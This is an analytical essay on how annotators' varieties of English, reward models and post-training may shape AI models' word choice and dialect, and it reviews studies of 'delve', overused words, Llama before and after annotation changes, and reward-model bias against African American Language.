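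Next, the developer trains the main model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Developers usually measure that movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, and β is the size of the penalty, the result is:

final odds = original odds × e^(reward gap / β)

With β = 0.1, a model that originally wrote the two versions equally often ends up favoring "reply" by odds of e^(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7 to 1. It writes "reply" 88% of the time, although annotators chose it only 55% of the time. With β = 1, it would write "reply" 55% of the time, matching the annotators. Real training may stop well short of the best trade-off, so a developer might see odds lower than 7 to 1.

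The reward model also has to learn the preference from the comparisons. It takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish a 55% preference from chance, and most pairs of responses differ in many ways besides one phrase. Tens of thousands of comparisons might be enough to reveal a preference for a common greeting or spelling, but probably not for a rare idiom.

*Verbalized Sampling*, by contrast, measures familiarity by the language model's own probabilities, so training can only exaggerate the model's existing tendencies. With a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, original odds of 2 to 1 would become 64 to 1, but even odds would stay even. If familiarity instead depends on what the annotators are used to, their ratings can push a model towards wording it did not originally favour.

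### When mixed backgrounds cancel out

When the weight *a* is small, the reward gap is approximately *a* multiplied by the annotators' average familiarity difference. In the illustration, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and *a* is 0.5, so the gap is about 0.20. The annotators' preferences therefore cancel only if the average is zero, and having equal numbers of people from each background does not guarantee that.

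| Annotators' familiarity with "reply" relative to "revert" | Choose "reply" | Reward gap | Final odds, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for everyone | 62% | 0.50 | 148 to 1 |
| +1 for 70%, −1 for 30% | 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 |
| +1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 0 | Even |
| +1 for half, −0.2 for half | 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 |
| +1 for half, −1 for half, plus 1 for everyone from a shared standard | 62% | 0.47 | 110 to 1 |

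The fourth row could describe a workforce divided equally between Americans who have rarely seen "revert" used this way and Indians who often see both words. The Indians' slight preference doesn't offset the Americans' strong one, so the result is the same as with a 70% majority.

In the last row, everyday habits cancel out exactly, but everyone has also learned at school or in an office that "reply" is correct in formal email. Pooling the ratings barely reduces the effect of that shared lesson. A company could hire equally from every English-speaking country and still teach its model one style of business English, if people in all those countries had learned the same style.

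How a developer combines votes also affects the result. If five people drawn from the 70/30 group judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority choice, "reply" wins 59% of the time instead of 55%, and the final odds rise from 7 to 1 to about 40 to 1. NVIDIA averaged ratings instead, but first it kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. This filtering removes careless ratings, but it may also remove ratings from someone whose English differs from the other raters'.

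When annotators' preferences cancel out, a model keeps its original bias. If it originally wrote "reply" nine times out of ten, a reward gap of zero leaves that rate unchanged. Annotators also can't express a preference between wordings they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found this problem with values. When they drew four responses from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security first, and models trained on such sets could not learn that some people prefer those responses. Similarly, if all the candidate responses are in standard American English, annotators' preferences between dialects will have little effect, however varied the workforce.

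### What guidelines and language tests could change

Familiarity should matter most when responses are otherwise close in quality. If the "reply" email were 2 points better in quality, the two groups would choose it 92% and 82% of the time, a difference of 10 percentage points instead of 24. Guidelines that direct raters' attention to facts or missing steps may also reduce the difference. HelpSteer3's annotators could look up claims and had to justify each choice in writing, and sounding odd is a weak reason to reject a response.

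Other instructions might give more weight to the annotator's own English. HelpSteer3's guidelines include a box to tick for awkward phrasing but don't specify to whom it should seem awkward. An annotator in Manila and one in Manchester could both follow this instruction carefully and tick the box for different responses. On a separate scale, annotators can record how simple or complex a response's language is without necessarily marking it down.

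On OpenAI's labelling screen, labellers marked whether each InstructGPT response was inappropriate for a "customer assistant". This wording may have led them to picture the same polite, corporate voice, whatever their own English was like. The instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations warned against assuming an American reader, for example by taking "football" to mean American football, but this warning concerns the meaning of words more than style.

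Selection changes the mix of annotators as well as the weight. Suppose a company tests applicants by comparing their rankings with its researchers' rankings. Suppose also that the choice depends on wording in a fifth of the test pairs, and that the researchers always choose "reply". Applicants used to "reply" would then agree with the researchers about 5 percentage points more often overall than equally careful applicants used to "revert". For applicants near a 75% cutoff, that difference could decide who gets the job.

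### Taught standards and everyday usage

The formula refers to the English an annotator knows, but most people know several kinds. Someone in Lagos may speak one way to friends, write another way to a bank and expect a third from a computer. The score should depend on how usual the wording seems for an assistant's written answer, which may be very different from how the annotator talks.

Annotators have good reasons to favour the standard English they were taught. Schools and language examinations reward it, and an annotator who had to pass a grammar test to get the work may assume the employer wants the same standard in the responses. Annotators are also choosing for users they do not know, many of them abroad.

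An annotator's country is a poor predictor of which variety of English they will prefer. Philippine schools have long taught American English, so the Filipinos who ranked InstructGPT's responses may have favoured American phrasing about as often as their American colleagues did.

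## What tests of words, dialects and reward models show

The best-known claim that an AI system picked up its annotators' English concerns the word "delve". In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that an email proposing a new project contained the word, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many who objected were Nigerian. Pulse Nigeria quotes the author Elnathan John, who was angry at being forced to learn a colonial language and then told that nobody uses such a basic word in real life. BusinessDay quotes Oluyomi Ojo, the founder of Printivo, who said that Nigerians have a particular vocabulary for emails and that Americans write as they speak.

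Alex Hern suggested a link to annotators in a Guardian column that month, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. As Willison (2024) summarises it, companies such as OpenAI often outsource annotation to countries like Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. If those annotators prefer responses in the formal English they use themselves, ChatGPT could learn to write that way.

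Other explanations for the resemblance don't involve annotators. Olang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, recalls preparing for Kenya's primary school examination by memorising lists of impressive words and linking every paragraph to the next. Olang thinks ChatGPT sounds similar because it learned from books, academic papers and legal documents, which belong to the same formal tradition that colonial schools taught. A commenter quoted by TheCable said that people who learn English mainly from writing use "written-first" words. An article excerpted by ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, mentions another popular explanation, that AI models pick up regional usage from the internet.

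If Olang is right, Kenyan prose and ChatGPT's prose could resemble each other even if no Kenyan had ever rated a response.

### Counting the word

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts, it used "delves" 183 times per million words. The rate was 3.2 in abstracts of scientific preprints, 0.8 in a collection of mostly news texts, and 0.5 on Wikipedia. The word's frequency in these kinds of text therefore does not fully explain ChatGPT's rate, though OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what text it trained the model on.

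Juzek and Ward also searched the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most of its national varieties. They found no variety in which the overused words were especially common, and took this as evidence against the Nigerian explanation. But a million words is a small sample for studying a rare word. If Americans used "delve" twice per million words and Nigerians eight times, the samples would contain about two and eight examples. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if both groups used the word equally often.

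Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as common in Nigerian writing as in American. The comparison is based on pairs of neighbouring words, and "delve" appeared in 5 of about 400,000 Nigerian pairs and 22 of 7 million American pairs. Each use of a word normally belongs to two pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so the 5 Nigerian pairs represent only two or three uses, which could all come from one writer. That is too few to settle whether Nigerians use the word more.

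The overused words also change from one model to the next. In abstracts by GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" fell to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that annotators may have reacted to the overuse, though the difference might also come from their method. National varieties of English don't change that quickly, so a dialect alone can't explain which words a model overuses.

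### Llama before and after a shutdown in Nigeria

Chooi looked for a broader influence on style. In March 2024 Remotasks, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Chooi reasoned that Nigerians had probably helped train Meta's Llama 2 models, released in July 2023, but not Llama 3.1, released in July 2024.

For each generation, Chooi compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with a chat model, which has also had post-training. Post-training usually includes example responses to imitate and then preference comparisons. Chooi measured how much each model's word pairs differed from those in samples of Nigerian and American English, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (nothing in common).

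| Model | Distance from Nigerian sample | Distance from American sample | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Post-training moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both the Nigerian and American samples. Chooi concludes that it moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it, but Llama 2 only moved 0.0033 less far from the Nigerian sample than from the American one. A difference that small is weak evidence when there is only one set of generated text per model.

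The base models were also closer to the Nigerian sample, although no annotator had influenced them. This suggests that the two samples differ in subject or genre as well as nationality, a problem Chooi acknowledges. If the Nigerian sample contains more formal prose, any training that makes a model more formal will make its English seem more Nigerian.

Llama 2's chat model did become more formal, for instance preferring "it is" to "it's", while Llama 3.1's moved towards contractions. Chooi links the formality to Nigerian schools, where formal English is a mark of education. But Meta might also have changed its example responses or its instructions about tone between the two releases. The counts of "delve" don't support the Nigerian explanation. In similar amounts of text, Llama 2's chat model produced 7 word pairs containing "delve", while Llama 3.1's, which Nigerians supposedly did not help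 to train, produced 12.

### An experiment with African and Asian participants

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people choose text containing words that language models overuse. To identify these words, they had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's, an 86-fold increase.

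They then made 30 pairs of abstracts of about 100 words each. The abstracts in a pair had the same content, but one contained many of the words that post-training had made more common and the other contained few. They excluded abstracts with the most notorious AI words, so the experiment did not test "delve", the word that started the dispute.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people on Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each participant chose between the two versions of each of 20 abstracts. After Juzek and Ward excluded people who failed attention checks, read too fast or answered too few questions, 213 participants and 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

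Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made many choices and each pair received about 135. They checked the result with a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the significance test they report for it compares 52.4% with zero instead of the 50% expected from random choices. Their figures imply a standard error of 0.524 / 33.2, or about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of about 49% to 56%. The experiment suggests a slight preference but can't rule out that there was none.

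Even a real preference of 52.4% would not easily explain an 86-fold increase. Under the training formula described earlier, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.10. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. Multiplying them by 86 would require a β of about 0.02, which would let the model move much further from its original behaviour. The 52.4% figure is also for whole abstracts containing several overused words, so the preference for any one of them was probably smaller.

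Participants chose the version heavy in overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out. In their 2024 study, 201 participants in India similarly chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time when the other began with a sentence containing "delve". If public complaints have made people wary of these words, new experiments can't recreate the choices of annotators who worked before the complaints began.

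Neither experiment varied participants' language backgrounds. Without Americans or Britons judging the same abstracts, nobody can tell whether the African participants liked the words more than other people would. Juzek and Ward say age could matter too, because annotators tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Or annotators who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, whichever English they speak.

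### How else a word can become common

Several parts of training could make a model overuse a word, and each should leave different evidence.

| Possible source | What one would expect to find | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train the base model | The base model already overuses the word | Llama 3.2's base model rarely used "nuanced" |
| Example responses | Overuse begins before any preference training | Juzek and Ward compared only the base and final models |
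| Style guides | Annotators from every country favour the word when they follow the guide | Not tested |
| AI graders | Overuse also appears in models trained without human preferences | Not tested for these words |
| Text that annotators paste from another AI model | The overused words match that model's | 28 of 32 words reported as typical of AI text also rose in Llama, but other causes could explain this |
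| Annotators' own variety of English | Annotators who speak it favour the word more than others do | Not tested |

The text used to train base models is the least likely source of "nuanced", at least by itself, because the increase came later. But it could contribute indirectly if a base model has learned from it that experts write formally. Rewarding that model for sounding like an expert may then make it use formal words more, even if no annotator specifically liked those words.

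The effect of training on preferences is harder to separate from the effect of training on example responses. Juzek and Ward note that nobody has shown that training on example responses causes overuse, but it still could. Some popular collections of examples contain conversations with ChatGPT, so a model trained on them can pick up ChatGPT's vocabulary directly. The same could happen if a person paid to write examples secretly used ChatGPT, and the developer would then record its words as human writing. None of the studies described here measures how often people do this.

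The overused words alone aren't enough to identify who preferred them, because several groups could like the same word and training turns a slight preference into a large difference in output. Juzek and Ward's list includes both "firstly", which is more common in British than American writing, and the American spelling "behavioral", so someone could find evidence in it for either British or American influence. A developer could provide stronger evidence by publishing the annotators' original choices along with their language backgrounds.

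### Reward models and African American Language

Reward models allow a more direct test than finished AI systems, because researchers can give them two versions of a text and compare the scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this with African American Language and White Mainstream English, their term for what is usually called standard American English. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada.

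One study tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse response, before and after software rewrote all the text in African American Language. The software changed the grammar, then the spelling to suggest pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate at identifying the better response in the rewritten version. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points and by as much as 7, and the drop was significant for 12 models. In one example, the request "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". One reward model favoured a refusal in the original version but a response that gave out a PIN in the rewritten one.

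All 17 reward models also scored the standard English version of a response higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the request was in African American Language, so a developer using them would train its model to answer those requests in standard English.

The results were different for 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in African American Language paired with standard versions by other writers. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the African American versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were less suitable for reward models because they were not responses to anything. Awkward rewriting could also explain the contrast. Software had produced the African American versions in the benchmark, whereas people had produced the standard versions of the tweets. In both cases, reward models might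 have given the rewritten text lower scores because it sounded less natural. In earlier research, speakers of African American Language rated similar rewrites only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that reward models gave higher scores to words and word fragments found only in African American Language than to those found only in standard English, when each appeared alone. In full reasoning problems, the penalty for African American Language depended on the task and the model. This suggests that reward models don't simply penalise unfamiliar words, since those words should then have scored lower on their own too.

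Mire and colleagues did not study the annotators behind these reward models, and some of the models were not trained on human judgements. One, a version of Tülu 2, was trained on GPT-4's judgements and still gave higher scores to the standard versions of benchmark responses, so the bias does not require human annotators. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models show more bias when they compare texts in the two varieties than when they rate each text separately. A developer that replaces annotators with AI graders could therefore strengthen the bias.

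The base model may also contribute, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested predicted standard English more readily, even when continuing a passage in African American Language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests something similar for whole languages. A reward model built on a Chinese company's model scored responses most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while two built on American models were biased towards English.

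### Prestige or difficulty

A reward model might give African American Language a low score because annotators are unfamiliar with the dialect and mark down wording they find hard to read. Annotators may also understand the dialect perfectly but reject it because they think it unsuitable for a professional assistant or look down on its speakers. Both reactions would lead to the same choice, so a reward model would learn the same preference from either.

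Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English, including for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The participants spoke the variety themselves, so difficulty understanding it is an unlikely explanation. They may have been applying the norm that assistants use standard English, or they may have found the chatbot's version of their speech false or patronising. Hiring more annotators who speak a dialect would therefore not necessarily lead a model to use it.

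Prejudice can also enter through the base model's training text. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten language models from several parts of the world for negative associations with African American Language. Nine showed raised levels of these associations when the speaker was a possible neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a possible roommate. The researchers attribute this to web text, because the developers are in different countries but train their models on similar material. This explanation is plausible, but post-training might also have contributed.

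As with "The car needs washed", researchers could help to separate prestige from difficulty by measuring how quickly annotators read each version.

### US, Indian and Nigerian English before and after training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested how well models understand different varieties of English at each stage of training. The models had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian.

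Base models guessed correctly only about 5% to 8% of the time, with little difference between American, Nigerian and Indian conversations. Training on example responses improved accuracy for all three but created a gap between them. One model's accuracy rose by 36.3 percentage points for American conversations, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Preference training changed the results much less, although it significantly improved one model's accuracy for American conversations alone. After all the training, the gap between varieties was as large as 17.1 points in some models.

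The study is two years old and tested small models, but it is still useful because it separated the stages of training. Most of the gap arose before preference training, so annotators' choices between responses can't have caused that part. The clear improvements were in models whose preference training used GPT-4's judgements rather than people's. The base models also performed too badly to show much of a gap, and they might already have known more about American English but been unable to use that knowledge in the game. Some of the difference could come from hints that relied on local knowledge.

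Ryan and colleagues also found that a bias in a reward model does not always carry over to the model trained with it. The Starling reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the chat model trained with it did not seem to adopt this bias. Mire and colleagues' scores therefore show what a reward model would encourage, but researchers still need to test how the trained model writes.

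*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) tested whether preference data can change a model's dialect. In two public preference datasets, fewer than 1% of the requests contained recognisable dialect. The researchers retrained a small model with added pairs in which the preferred response was in African American Language or Singlish, a variety spoken in Singapore. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs did not make the model more likely to answer users in their own variety. Adding 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, increased that likelihood only slightly and unevenly. Dialect features also began to appear in the model's answers to users who wrote standard English.

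This makes it unlikely that a few dialect speakers among thousands of annotators could give a model their grammar. It is weaker evidence about single words such as "delve", because choosing one acceptable word over another is a much smaller change than switching dialect. *DiaLLM* (2026) found another obstacle to training models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Rewarding features listed in an atlas of English varieties raised the models' scores but did not make their writing recognisable as the intended variety.

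### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given the same pairs of responses to annotators who use different varieties of English and compared their choices. PRISM's participants came from many countries, but they rated responses in their own conversations, so a difference in ratings between countries could come from the topics they chose. Juzek and Ward's Indian and African participants judged different abstracts.

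*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) gives a hint that people's tastes in English vary even within a country. Two annotators from each country rated the fluency of stories in their own language and in English. In the Egyptian set, their ratings correlated at 0.9 for stories in Standard Arabic but 0.0 for stories in English. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have preferred different dialects or styles. But two people can't represent a country, and if nearly all the English stories were fluent, small random differences in the ratings could also produce a correlation near zero.

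A proper comparison would have to be large. If one group chose responses with a certain word 52.4% of the time and another chose them 50% of the time, researchers would need about 6,800 choices from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each person made many choices. To attribute the difference to language, they would also need groups of similar age and education, working under the same instructions and time limits. Developers can collect this many choices, since some datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons.
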